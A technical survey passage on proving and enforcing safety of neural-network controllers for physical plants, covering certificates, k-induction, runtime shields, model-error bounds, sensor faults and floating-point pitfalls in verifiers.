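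The certificate $V$ also proves that the spacecraft reaches its goal. $V$ is at most $\beta$ at the start, at least $\alpha > \beta$ in unsafe states, and never below $\gamma$. Wherever $V$ is at most $\beta$ and the spacecraft has not yet reached its goal, $V$ must fall by at least $\varepsilon$ per step. $V$ can fall by that much at most $(\beta - \gamma)/\varepsilon$ times, so the spacecraft reaches the goal within about that many steps. It cannot pass through an unsafe state on the way, because $V$ never rises above $\beta$ before it gets there.

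The training program adjusts the controller and the certificate together. A verifier named Marabou then searches for states that break a condition. The program adds those states to the training data and trains again, and the cycle repeats until Marabou finds no more. This process proved that the docking controller stays safe and reaches its destination. The same team's attempts with reachability analysis all failed. In one attempt, they divided the state space into cells and recorded which cells the spacecraft could reach from each cell. The over-approximation produced loops and escape routes that they couldn't rule out, however small they made the cells.

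### k-induction

An N-step check can form part of a proof by k-induction that the system is safe at every step. The first part of the proof is a bounded check that the first $k$ states of every trajectory are safe. The second part checks that any $k$ consecutive safe states the controlled plant could pass through, from any starting point, are always followed by another safe state. If both checks succeed, every state of every trajectory is safe.

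Suppose the tank's controller brakes until the inflow is zero and then holds it there. With $k = 1$ the second part fails, because level 90 with inflow 1 is safe but the next level is 91. It also fails with $k = 13$, because an empty tank with an inflow of 13 passes through 13 safe levels, the last of them exactly 90, and then overflows. It succeeds with $k = 14$. An overflow after 14 safe levels would require an inflow of at least 14 at the first of them, so the level would rise by at least $14 + 13 + \dots + 2 = 104$ per cent between the first and the last, which is more than the tank holds. This controller is therefore safe for ever if the first 14 levels are safe from every allowed starting state.

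Mandal and colleagues used k-induction on the docking problem to prove progress rather than safety. They wanted to show that the spacecraft eventually starts moving towards its target. Because its distance from the target may grow for a while as it turns round, they proved the weaker property that within some number of steps $k$, either the distance or the speed falls by a fixed amount. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling by that amount until it was below zero, which is impossible.

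The verifier checked positions within 25 metres of the target along each axis, divided into 71 regions. The property held in all of them, with $k$ between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. Half of the regions took less than two seconds to verify, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The proof covers only states inside the box that the researchers checked, so a spacecraft that drifted out of it would need a separate proof. The researchers did not prove that the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it has started to approach, and left this for future work.

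The researchers had to change the controller before verification worked. The original network had two layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every $k$ tested. In one counterexample, the spacecraft flew steadily away from the target for many steps before turning round. The researchers cut the layers to 20 neurons and changed the reward to favour direct approaches.

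### Finding an invariant automatically

Reachability analysis can also prove safety for all time if the sets it computes eventually stop adding new states. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) introduced the first such method for neural controllers. As before, the method over-approximates the set of states reachable at each step. If the newest set lies within the union of the earlier ones, later steps can't reach any state outside that union. The proof is then complete if none of the sets contains an unsafe state.

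Whether this happens depends on the shapes that enclose the states. In one test, a neural network controls a car that starts 20 to 40 metres behind another, and a state is unsafe if the cars have collided. Rectangular boxes store a separate range for each car's position but not the distance between the cars, so they produce a false collision. Octagons avoid this by tracking the distance, but they also track the cars' positions along the road. Those positions keep increasing, so every new set contains new states and the procedure never ends. Bacci and colleagues succeeded with a custom shape that tracks the distance but not the absolute position. A person had to supply that shape, though one choice worked for several controllers of the same plant.

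*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) adds a search that starts from every possible state, not just the allowed starting states, and computes where the plant can be after one step, two steps and so on. If the plant must be in a safe state after $t$ steps wherever it began, then every state from step $t$ onwards is safe, and only the earlier steps from the allowed starting states need a separate check.

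Hosseini and colleagues tested both searches on controllers that balance a pole on a cart, with four different limits on the pole's angle. For one controller, with two layers of 16 neurons, the verifier proved safety for all time at all four limits, in 12 seconds or less each, because the search had to look only one or two steps ahead. For another, with a single layer of 32 neurons, it ran out of time at two of the four limits, after 10,000 seconds each. On a moon-landing task with a larger network, the same tool needed between six and ten minutes to settle what could happen at step 10, so a proof for all time can be faster than one for a fixed horizon. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the general problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. The safety proofs for the cart apply to a simplified model, in which straight segments replace the trigonometric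 functions.

### Filtering each action

A runtime filter, or shield, gets round the need to prove anything about the learned controller. It checks each action just before the plant carries it out. When the controller proposes an action $a$, the filter does the following:

1. It searches for a plan of at most N actions that begins with $a$, keeps every predicted state safe, and ends in an invariant set.
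2. If it finds one, it applies $a$ and stores the rest of the plan.
3. If it finds none, it rejects $a$ and applies the next action of the plan it stored earlier.
4. If the stored plan has run out, the plant is in the invariant set, and the backup controller chooses the action.

This keeps the plant safe forever, although the filter plans at most N steps ahead. The proof is by induction on the claim that the filter always has a plan that leads safely from the current state into the invariant set. An empty plan is enough if the plant is already in the set. We assume the claim is true now. If the filter accepts the proposed action, the rest of the new plan is valid from the next state. If it rejects the action, the rest of the old plan is valid. If the old plan is empty, the backup controller keeps the plant in the set, so an empty plan is still valid. In each case, the next state is safe and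 the claim remains true. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, meaning that if the filter's problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step.

This filter keeps the tank safe when it starts at level 77 with an inflow of 4. The controller proposes to hold the inflow, but the filter finds no safe plan that begins that way, so it brakes instead, which brings the tank to level 81 with an inflow of 3. If the controller proposes to hold again, the filter accepts, because braking after that gives levels of 87, 89 and 90. From then on it accepts only braking until the inflow has stopped, and the level comes to rest at exactly 90.

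If the engineers hadn't found the full invariant set and knew only that a tank at or below 90 with no inflow is safe, every plan would have to bring the inflow to zero within N steps. With N = 3, the filter would never let the inflow rise above 2, even in a nearly empty tank, because a larger inflow would take too long to stop. A short horizon makes this filter restrictive but still safe, whereas the repeated three-step check was permissive and let the tank overflow.

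The induction proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model predicts the next state exactly, or the plan is safe under every disturbance that can occur.
- The filter knows the plant's true state.
- The invariant set really is invariant, and the equipment can always carry out the stored plan and the backup controller's actions. A stuck valve would break this assumption.
- The plant starts in a state from which a safe plan exists.
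- The constraint doesn't change while a stored plan is running, as it would if a new obstacle appeared in a robot's path.

### Two original designs

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced the predictive safety filter, which changes a proposed action as little as possible instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. At every step it solves

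$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - a \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \;\; x_i \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}, \;\; x_N \in \mathcal{C},$$

where $x_0$ is the current state, $f$ the model and each $u_i$ an action that the equipment can perform. If $a$ is safe, the answer is $u_0 = a$. If the problem has no solution, the filter solves it again with a horizon one step shorter than that of its last successful plan, and the remainder of that plan guarantees that a solution exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger first describe this version for a perfectly known model, then add safety margins for an uncertain one, which gives a guarantee at a chosen level of probability.

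*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the optimisation. The shield simulates one step of the learned controller and then up to N steps of a backup policy. If the simulated plant safely reaches an invariant set, the shield allows the learned controller's action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. This check requires only about N model evaluations per step and starts only from the plant's current state, whereas a proof made in advance has to cover every state that might occur.

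Bastani's backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy brings the robot towards a safe resting point, such as standing still or hovering, and a second policy keeps it there. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the shield simulates it before every decision that relies on it. A bad recovery policy fails the simulation more often, so the robot performs worse but stays safe. The second policy does need a proof, especially where the resting point is unstable, as with an upright pole. Bastani obtains one for polynomial dynamics. For other systems, Bastani uses a polynomial approximation and acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee no longer applies, though the approximation is accurate enough to work in practice.

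Both designs are sensitive to errors in the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it allows constraint violations at a penalty, and they prove that it steers the plant back towards states where the original filter works. The plant may still break the constraint on the way back. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, handle random disturbances by sampling trajectories to estimate how far the plant may stray from its plan. Their guarantee therefore holds only with high probability.

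### A budget for risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that limits how much risk can accumulate over a run. The shield learns the dynamics from data and predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each of the next N steps. It accepts an action only if all the ellipsoids stay within the safe set and the last lies inside an invariant set. Each check may be wrong with some small probability, and the risk over the whole run is at most the sum of these probabilities. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.9. This bound depends on conditions such as a well-calibrated model, and on a backup controller and invariant set that engineers must supply.

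The fully trained system had no violations in five runs on each of ten simulated tasks. Two standard algorithms that limit only the expected cost had violations in most tasks. One of them, PPO-Lagrangian, had an unsafe outcome in every run on four tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield permitted some violations early in training, before the dynamics model had enough data.

### Computing time

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how much work a filter adds to each decision in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 controllers to steer a particle around obstacles and selected the best five. None of the five collided in 100 trials, but a verifier found inputs that would make each of them move unsafely. In a further test without a shield, they had collision rates of 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. If those are rates per trial, the most likely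 outcome for each controller was no collisions in 100 trials.

With a shield there were no collisions, but an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without one. Most of that computation had no effect, because the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore used a verifier in advance to find the regions where the controller's decisions are always safe, and switched the shield on only outside them. The shield was then active for 29 to 45 per cent of the time, and computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times the unshielded level. The preparation took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 hours per controller on a computing cluster. On a second task, robot navigation, computing time fell from about 4.5 times the unshielded level to between 1.5 and 3.6 times, but there they skipped the formal verification and used a statistical estimate of which regions were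 safe.

The verifier in this method examines single decisions, which isn't enough for a plant with momentum such as the tank.

For a filter that predicts several steps, the amount of computation also depends on the horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli report that their filter's computation grows roughly in proportion to N. By a formula they quote, a filter that relied on sampling would have to simulate about 46,000 trajectories for each decision to achieve a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 with 99 per cent confidence. Slow checks need not be dangerous because, as Bastani points out, the shield can treat a check that runs out of time as failed and use the backup policy.

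### Excessive caution

A filter can keep a plant safe but prevent it from completing its task. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained a simulated robot to cross a small grid, then put new obstacles in its path. A simple shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented collisions, but the robot stayed in front of the obstacle forever.

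Jin and colleagues' own shield uses a model to predict the effects of its corrections and chooses the safe action that looks best for the task. With a prediction horizon of 0, the robot still got stuck in a loop. With a horizon of 1, it found a way round that was about 6 per cent longer than the shortest path, and with a horizon of 2, about 5 per cent longer, while the computing time rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. All three versions were equally safe because the horizon affects only performance, and the safety guarantee comes from a fallback controller that Jin and colleagues assume they already have.

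The simple shield did better in another test, where a closed gate blocked the way until the third step, because waiting in front of the gate happened to be the best strategy. Moving obstacles are much harder to handle. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, a shield that looks three steps ahead has to avoid up to 25 cells, which is more than half of each grid in these experiments.

Ruling out every risk can also make a controller perform worse. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in wind that sometimes pushed it off course. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way round a building. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk of a crash within 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. With these shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield. Whether a 3 per cent risk is acceptable depends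 on how much harm a crash would do, and for a drone over a busy street it presumably isn't.

Shielding reduced reward most in two of Goodall and Belardinelli's tasks. When the goal was to move a cart at a steady speed while balancing a pole, their shielded controller earned a reward of 31, against 152 for an unshielded one that was safe in 98 per cent of cases. On a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never acted. The robot never fell, but its reward of 1,000 was only the bonus for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and to the size of the invariant set they could verify. Finding large enough sets for complex machines remains an open problem.

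### Plants that cannot rest

Most of these designs depend on a state in which the plant can safely stop. A drone can hover, a car can brake and the tank can close its inflow. Bastani argues that most robots of interest have such a state, but some plants don't. A fixed-wing aircraft falls if it stops, and a reactor that produces heat needs cooling for as long as the reaction continues. An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and switching it off is one of the failures its operators try to prevent.

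Such a plant can still have an invariant set. The aircraft, for example, can circle as long as it has fuel. But the set consists of states in which the plant is running, and the backup controller has to keep it running under every disturbance the guarantee covers. Engineers would need to prove that the backup controller is safe without any time limit, and the filter was meant to spare them that kind of proof for the learned controller.

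## The learned dynamics model and the real plant

A safety proof over a model carries over to the plant only if the model allows everything the plant can do. Fulton and Platzer (2018) write in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that formal verification gives a high degree of confidence, "but only if reality matches the verified model".

Most learned models don't meet this condition, because they return a single best guess $f(s, a)$ for the next state, and the plant nearly always ends up in a slightly different one. In the model, a controller that starts braking at level 80 with an inflow of 4 brings the level to rest at exactly 90 after four steps. If unmeasured rain adds 0.1 to the level at each step, it reaches 90.4 after four steps and the tank overflows, even though the proof contains no mistake.

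To cover the plant, the model has to return a set of possible next states that always includes the true one:

$$F(s, a, w) \in \{\, s' : \lVert s' - f(s,a) \rVert \le e \,\} \quad \text{for every } s, a, w \text{ that the proof covers.}$$

If this holds at every step, each real trajectory is also one of the model's trajectories, so a proof about all of the model's trajectories also applies to the plant. With $e = 0.1$ for the tank's level, the fourth level lies between 89.6 and 90.4, and the verifier correctly does not certify the plan. The number $e$ must bound the largest error, but developers usually report the average. A model with an average error of 0.01 can still be wrong by 5 in a state that is rare in the data.

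### How the error grows

A small error at one step shifts the starting point of the next prediction. Let $g$ be one step of the real plant with its controller, $\hat g$ the same step in the model, and $\delta_t$ the distance between the real state $s_t$ and the predicted state $\hat s_t$. Let $L$ be the sensitivity of the model with its controller, so that two states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart one step later. Then

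$$\delta_{t+1} \;\le\; \lVert g(s_t) - \hat g(s_t) \rVert + \lVert \hat g(s_t) - \hat g(\hat s_t) \rVert \;\le\; e + L\,\delta_t .$$

If the prediction starts from the true state, repeating this N times gives

$$\delta_N \;\le\; e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{N-1}) \;=\; e\,\frac{L^N - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \ne 1),$$

and $\delta_N \le Ne$ if $L = 1$. For a one-step error of 0.1, the bound takes these values:

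| Sensitivity L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 116 |

An error bound of 116 per cent is useless because the tank level can only vary between 0 and 100 per cent. Bringing the bound below 1 per cent at 50 steps with $L = 1.1$ would require a one-step error of less than 0.0009. Better data help little, since halving $e$ extends a long horizon by only about seven steps. Real errors often partly cancel and stay well below the bound, but a proof must also cover the cases where they don't.

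Feedback can stop the error from growing. If the tank follows a list of inflows fixed in advance, $L$ is 1 and every error stays in the tank. The controller that sets the inflow to $-0.5(h - 80)$ measures the level at each step and removes half of any deviation, so $L$ is 0.5 and the error never exceeds $2e$, however long the run. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) generalize this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. The plant carries out the planned action plus a correction, $u = v + K(x - z)$, where $x$ is the real state, $z$ the planned one and $K$ a matrix of gains. In a linear model $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, each step multiplies the gap between $x$ and $z$ by $A + BK$ and adds a new error. The gap stays bounded if repeated multiplication by $A + BK$ would shrink it to zero without new errors.

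Corrections need spare capacity, because a pump already running at full power can't pump harder. Gronauer and colleagues therefore plan with a reduced range of actions and keep the rest for feedback.

### Bounding the one-step error

A finite set of measurements cannot determine $e$ by itself, because the plant could behave differently in any unmeasured state, so every method adds an assumption.

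Physical knowledge is the oldest source of such bounds. Engineers may know the equations of a tank and be unsure only of the pump's strength, which they know to within a range. The resulting bound holds even in states without data, unless the equations omit something, as they omitted the rain in the example above.

Smoothness allows engineers to extend measurements to nearby states. Suppose the model's error changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and every state is within a distance $r$ of a measured one. Then, with noise-free measurements,

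$$e \;\le\; (\text{largest measured error}) + M r .$$

If the largest measured error in the tank is 0.05, $M$ is 0.05, and there is a measurement every 2 per cent of the level, then $r$ is 1 and $e$ is at most 0.1. The value of $M$ has to come from a source other than the measurements, because measurements can give a lower bound on $M$ but not an upper bound. The measurements must also be dense. At ten values per variable, a plant with one state variable needs ten measurements and a drone with twelve needs a trillion.

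A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each state. The standard deviation is small near the data and large far from it. The usual guarantee is that, with a chosen probability, the real dynamics lie within some multiple of the standard deviation from the mean at every state. This guarantee assumes that the real dynamics are as smooth as the engineer specified in the model. If they are rougher, the predicted range may be too narrow. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, note that Akametalu and colleagues used Gaussian processes to develop safe controllers in 2014, but object that most modern reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead.

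For neural networks, a common substitute is an ensemble of networks trained on the same task, whose disagreement is used as a measure of their error. This takes little computation, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

The remaining approach is to widen the model's band until it contains all or nearly all of the recorded behaviour. This requires no theory of the plant, but it assumes that future transitions will resemble the recorded ones. A new controller takes the plant to new states, and one trained on the model may even steer the plant towards states where the model is wrong.

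### Reachable sets that include model error

Gupta and Hwang widened a neural network's predictions to account for model error and then computed reachable sets. They trained the network on part of the recorded data, measured its errors on the rest, and derived a range for the error in each state variable. Their method treats the model error as an adversarial disturbance that can take any value in this range at every moment. It solves a differential equation to find every state the plant could reach under such a disturbance.

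Gupta and Hwang tested the method on a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone, each with a controller trained to avoid obstacles. Both reachable sets overlapped an obstacle. For the ground robot, the set computed from the true dynamics did too. They then ran the analysis backwards from the obstacles to find the starting states that could lead to a collision. This separated the safe starts from the unsafe ones, and for the drone the result was conservative compared with randomly sampled trajectories. An operator could therefore use even an unsafe controller by restricting where it starts. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the software had handled at most about ten.

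*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) presents VELM, a system that learns a formula for the dynamics instead of a neural network. A search program tries combinations of arithmetic operations, sines and cosines until one fits the recorded transitions. For a pole balanced on a cart, part of the learned formula was that the cart's position changes by 0.02 times its speed at each step, which is right if a step lasts 0.02 seconds. Using a formula reduces the over-approximation errors that build up quickly when a verifier analyses a neural dynamics model over many steps.

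VELM then does the following:

1. It widens the formula to a band, $f(s,a) \pm \varepsilon$, just large enough to contain every recorded transition.
2. It trains a simple controller to imitate the neural one. The simple controller is linear in the state, with different coefficients at each step.
3. It adjusts the simple controller until reachability analysis proves it safe for the whole task, whatever errors occur within the band. The proof yields a safe region for each step.
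4. During operation, a shield accepts the neural controller's action only if every next state in the band lies inside one of the regions for the steps so far or the next one. Otherwise, the simple controller acts.

Wang and Zhu show that if the plant leaves the band with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, the state after $t$ steps is safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$. For $\delta = 0.001$, this bound is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. They say that $\delta$ will be small with enough data, but give no formula for the amount needed.

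In ten simulated tasks, VELM had 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps during training than SPICE, an earlier shield that learns a neural model and checks only a few steps ahead. Nearly all of VELM's violations occurred in the first round of training, when there was no model yet and a random controller ran without a shield. Engineers could not run a random controller unshielded in a real chemical plant, so they would have to begin with records from an existing controller. VELM's rewards matched those of an unshielded algorithm in nine of the ten tasks. The exception was a model of a molecular network that starts close to its unsafe region, where the shield replaced 49 per cent of the actions.

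VELM also checks its model against each new batch of data. If any real transition falls outside the band, VELM learns a new formula and builds a new shield. In that case, the old proof did not hold for at least one step of the run that just ended.

### Ensemble certification

Gronauer and colleagues start with safer data, collected using a crude controller that keeps the plant near its starting point. They train five small neural networks to model the dynamics from 8,000 samples, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 samples per second. For each proposed action, a filter searches for an N-step plan, and each network predicts an ellipsoid of possible states at every step. The filter accepts the action only if all five sequences of ellipsoids stay within the constraints and end in a region where the crude controller should be able to keep the plant safe.

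The safety argument requires the real state to lie inside one of the five ellipsoids, or at least between them, at each step. Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption of an accurate model "very strong", because the networks are reliable only where there are data. The final region is also an estimate. The program draws it around states where the filter previously found a plan, and the filter judged those plans by the networks' own predictions. Every entry of the correction matrix $K$ was 0.5 for all four plants, so the feedback was not designed to shrink the error in each plant.

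Even so, the filter had far fewer violations than most of the five other methods tested on a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a robot arm and a drone. It reached zero violations only on the pendulum, and only after the researchers added a rough physical model to the networks. The model's parameters were off by 20 per cent, but adding it cut violations about tenfold. This suggests that for a plant with known physics, adding even approximate equations may reduce violations more than adding another network. In the pendulum experiments, violations fell with larger ensembles and rose with longer horizons, as one would expect if errors build up along the prediction. In most cases the filter failed to find a plan in at most 2 per cent of steps, but in the worst case, on the robot arm, it failed in 39 per cent.

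### RAMPS

RAMPS, a filter from Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, handles much larger systems by using a linear model, $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Bu_t + c$. For complicated plants, $z$ is a longer list of features that a neural network computes from the state, chosen so that they change in a nearly linear way. If a constraint has the form $p^\top z + b \le 0$, the filter keeps the predicted state at step $j$ away from the limit by a margin of at least

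$$E_j = \varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{j-1} \lVert p^\top A^k \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the one-step error in each variable and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. Each term measures how much an error made $k$ steps earlier can move the constrained quantity now. For the tank, whose state is the level and the inflow, the sum is $j(j+1)/2$. An error of 0.1 in both variables therefore requires a margin of 1.5 after five steps and 5.5 after ten, because a wrong inflow keeps adding water. RAMPS looks at most five steps ahead and measures the state again before each decision, so these errors have little time to grow.

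The bound $\varepsilon$ comes from data that the model did not see in training. If it is the 99th percentile of the errors in $n$ independent samples, Ambadkar and colleagues prove that a new error exceeds it with probability at most

$$\delta = 0.01 + \frac{1}{(2n)^{1/3}} + \frac{1}{4 \cdot 2^{1/3}\, n^{2/3}},$$

and that a run of K steps is safe with probability at least $1 - K\delta$. A million samples give a $\delta$ of about 0.018, and the guarantee is then empty for any run longer than 55 steps. Even with unlimited data, it is empty from step 100. The theorem also requires the filter to find a plan at every step, which it did more than 98 per cent of the time. A plan in RAMPS doesn't have to end in an invariant set, so a plan at one step is no assurance of a plan at the next.

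The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. This table gives the average number of violations during training for three methods that limit expected cost and for three versions of RAMPS:

| Simulated task | Expected-cost methods | RAMPS |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91–184 | 25–69 |
| One-legged hopper | 620–703 | 49–193 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 122–185 | 7–26 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 1,221–1,883 | 111–242 |
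| Humanoid | 172–319 | 11–154 |

The humanoid has 348 state variables, and the filter needed less than half a millisecond per decision on the tasks with reported times. VELM and the method of Gupta and Hwang work on systems with perhaps a dozen variables at most. When Ambadkar and colleagues tried VELM on the walking robots, it had more than 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps, though this result comes from the developers of a rival method. RAMPS did not reach zero violations on any task.

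Without the margin $E_j$, RAMPS continued to violate the safety constraints throughout training, whatever the other settings. A less accurate model needs a wider margin, which can make the controller safer but less useful. On the cheetah, plain linear regression had 7 violations and the more accurate model with learned features had 26, but linear regression also earned less reward.

### When the plant leaves the model

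During operation, a program can compare each prediction with what actually happened. For the tank, it would check after each step that

$$\lvert h_{t+1} - h_t - q_t \rvert \le 0.1 ,$$

and raise an alarm if this is false. For plants with continuous motion, the right test is less obvious. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 work uses a tool called ModelPlex, which derives the test from the model's differential equations, along with a proof that any transition that passes is one the model allows. The test may raise false alarms, but it does not pass a transition that the model rules out.

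In their design, a learning controller may choose only verified actions while the test passes. Once the test fails, the controller may try anything. They reason that a model known to be wrong is no basis for forbidding actions. One version of the training then rewards the controller for returning to states that the model describes. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a later paper, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) concede that this isn't very principled, and suggest that the system should build a corrected model and derive a new controller with a new proof. In a real plant, the natural response to an alarm is to switch to the backup controller, but the alarm also undermines the backup controller's safety proof if that proof uses the same model.

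An alarm also comes only after the plant has deviated from the model. If a blocked drain makes the level jump from 88 to 92 in one step, the alarm and the overflow coincide. Engineers can get some warning by setting the alarm at a narrower band than the proof requires, for example 0.05 instead of 0.1, so that slow wear in a pump triggers it while the guarantee still holds. A long period without alarms shows that the model was accurate for the states the plant visited, which may not include the states that matter in an emergency.

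### Several candidate models

If engineers don't know which of several models is right, the controller can act safely under all of them. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) takes this approach. Each candidate model has its own proof and tests. At every step, the controller may take only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates. The program removes any candidate that an observation contradicts.

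Suppose a second pipe, whose flow is not measured, may be open or closed. If open, it adds 2 per cent to the tank's level at each step. The level is 70, the measured inflow is 3, and the controller proposes to raise the inflow by 1. Later braking would stop the level at 83 if the pipe is closed but at 96 if it is open, so the program rejects the increase. It allows the controller to hold the inflow steady, because the level would then peak at 79 with the pipe closed or 90 with it open. The next reading is 73, which rules out the open pipe. The controller may now raise the inflow, since the level would peak at 86.

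Fulton and Platzer prove that the plant stays safe if one of the original candidate models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe under all the remaining candidates. Another version of the algorithm favours actions that help distinguish the candidates. If every state has a safe action that distinguishes each wrong model from the right one, this version eliminates the wrong models with probability 1.

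The researchers tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration. The method had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, whereas their 2018 method, which relied on a single model, had 204. The new method also earned more reward. The proofs don't strictly cover the code that ran, because the researchers simplified the models into discrete steps and translated the tests into Python by hand. A verified way to produce such code does exist.

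The unknown factor stayed the same during each run. If the second pipe opened an hour after the program had ruled it out, the theorem would no longer apply, because none of the remaining candidates would be accurate. The list of candidates also can't include a fault that nobody thought of. Even so, assuming that one of several models is right is a weaker assumption than assuming that a particular one is.

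### Sensors, delays and actuators

Even a perfect dynamics model needs to start from the right state. According to Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, most proofs about physical systems assume that the controller knows the state of the world, at least within an error bound. The other two assumptions they list are that designers know what every agent in that world might do and how those actions affect the quantities that matter for safety.

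If a sensor can be wrong by up to $\eta$, the starting error is $\eta$ instead of zero, and the error bound becomes

$$\delta_N \;\le\; L^N \eta + e\,\frac{L^N - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With $L = 1.1$, a sensor error of 0.1 adds almost 12 after 50 steps. The controller also chooses each later action from a noisy reading, so the verifier has to consider every reading that could occur at each step. When the state comes from a camera, the error may have no known bound. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues built a system that locates objects in video images and applies safety rules to their positions, but they leave open how to ensure that those positions are correct.

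An attacker who controls a sensor can make the error as large as they like, for example by reporting a level of 70 when the real level is 89. If the false readings follow the dynamics model, the runtime test passes at every step, because it checks only those readings. Detecting such an attack requires a measurement that the attacker can't change, such as a separate float switch wired directly to an alarm.

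Delay can make failure unavoidable from a state that would otherwise be safe. At level 77 with an inflow of 4, immediate braking stops the water at 87. If commands take one step to reach the valve, the inflow stays at 4 for another step, and the level rises to 81, 85, 88, 90 and 91, overflowing the tank. The remedy is to include commands still in transit in the state, so that the proof accounts for actions the controller can no longer change. This makes the state larger and the proof more computationally demanding.

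Engineers can model small actuator errors as disturbances. Fulton and Platzer's 2019 work includes an automatic procedure that adds a disturbance term for imperfect sensing and actuation, then adjusts the controller's rules and the proof. For faults such as a sticking valve, engineers can instead add a candidate model for each one they foresee. But if the valve sticks with an inflow of 1, no command will prevent an overflow, so the plant needs a second piece of equipment, such as an emergency drain.

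### Computer arithmetic

Mathematical proofs about neural networks usually treat them as functions of real numbers. Computers store most such numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of binary digits, and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In ordinary double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can give 0 when computed from left to right, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Graphics processors often split a sum among many parallel units, and the order of addition may change between runs.

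Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verification result. They used image classifiers and a verifier meant to prove that no small change to an image would alter the network's answer. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for tiny changes that altered the answer when the network actually ran. They tested 64 images with five implementations of the networks' calculations and found a wrongly certified image in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. CROWN did not certify any of the borderline images from the one dataset on which they tested it, because its looser bounds left a margin, but it did certify a network they had constructed to fool it.

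Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different computers. A hidden neuron calculates a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and certain results switch the network to wrong answers. One network classified 98 per cent of handwritten digits correctly when a graphics processor handled them ten at a time, but only 0.1 per cent when it handled them one at a time. The researchers tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including relatives of α,β-CROWN, against four kinds of hidden switch, and every configuration missed at least two. Running the verifier at higher precision would not solve this, because it would still analyse the ideal network instead of the one in use.

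These failures required either deliberately chosen inputs or a maliciously built network, and neither team tested a controller in a loop with a plant. For an honestly trained controller, rounding errors are probably far smaller than the errors in the dynamics model, and engineers who have a proven bound on the rounding errors can add it to $e$. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing that bound, for instance by proving a property for a range of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. The danger is greater when a plant operator buys a controller from a supplier and relies on a verifier to vet it.

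Jia and Rinard discuss several remedies. An exact solver could avoid rounding in the proof, but the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no common software library offers. A verifier can round every bound outwards so that the bounds always contain the true result, but the proof then depends on how the deployed program does its arithmetic, and the verifier's developers should state what they require of that arithmetic. Networks with coarsely rounded weights and activations can avoid the problem because every implementation gives the same answer.

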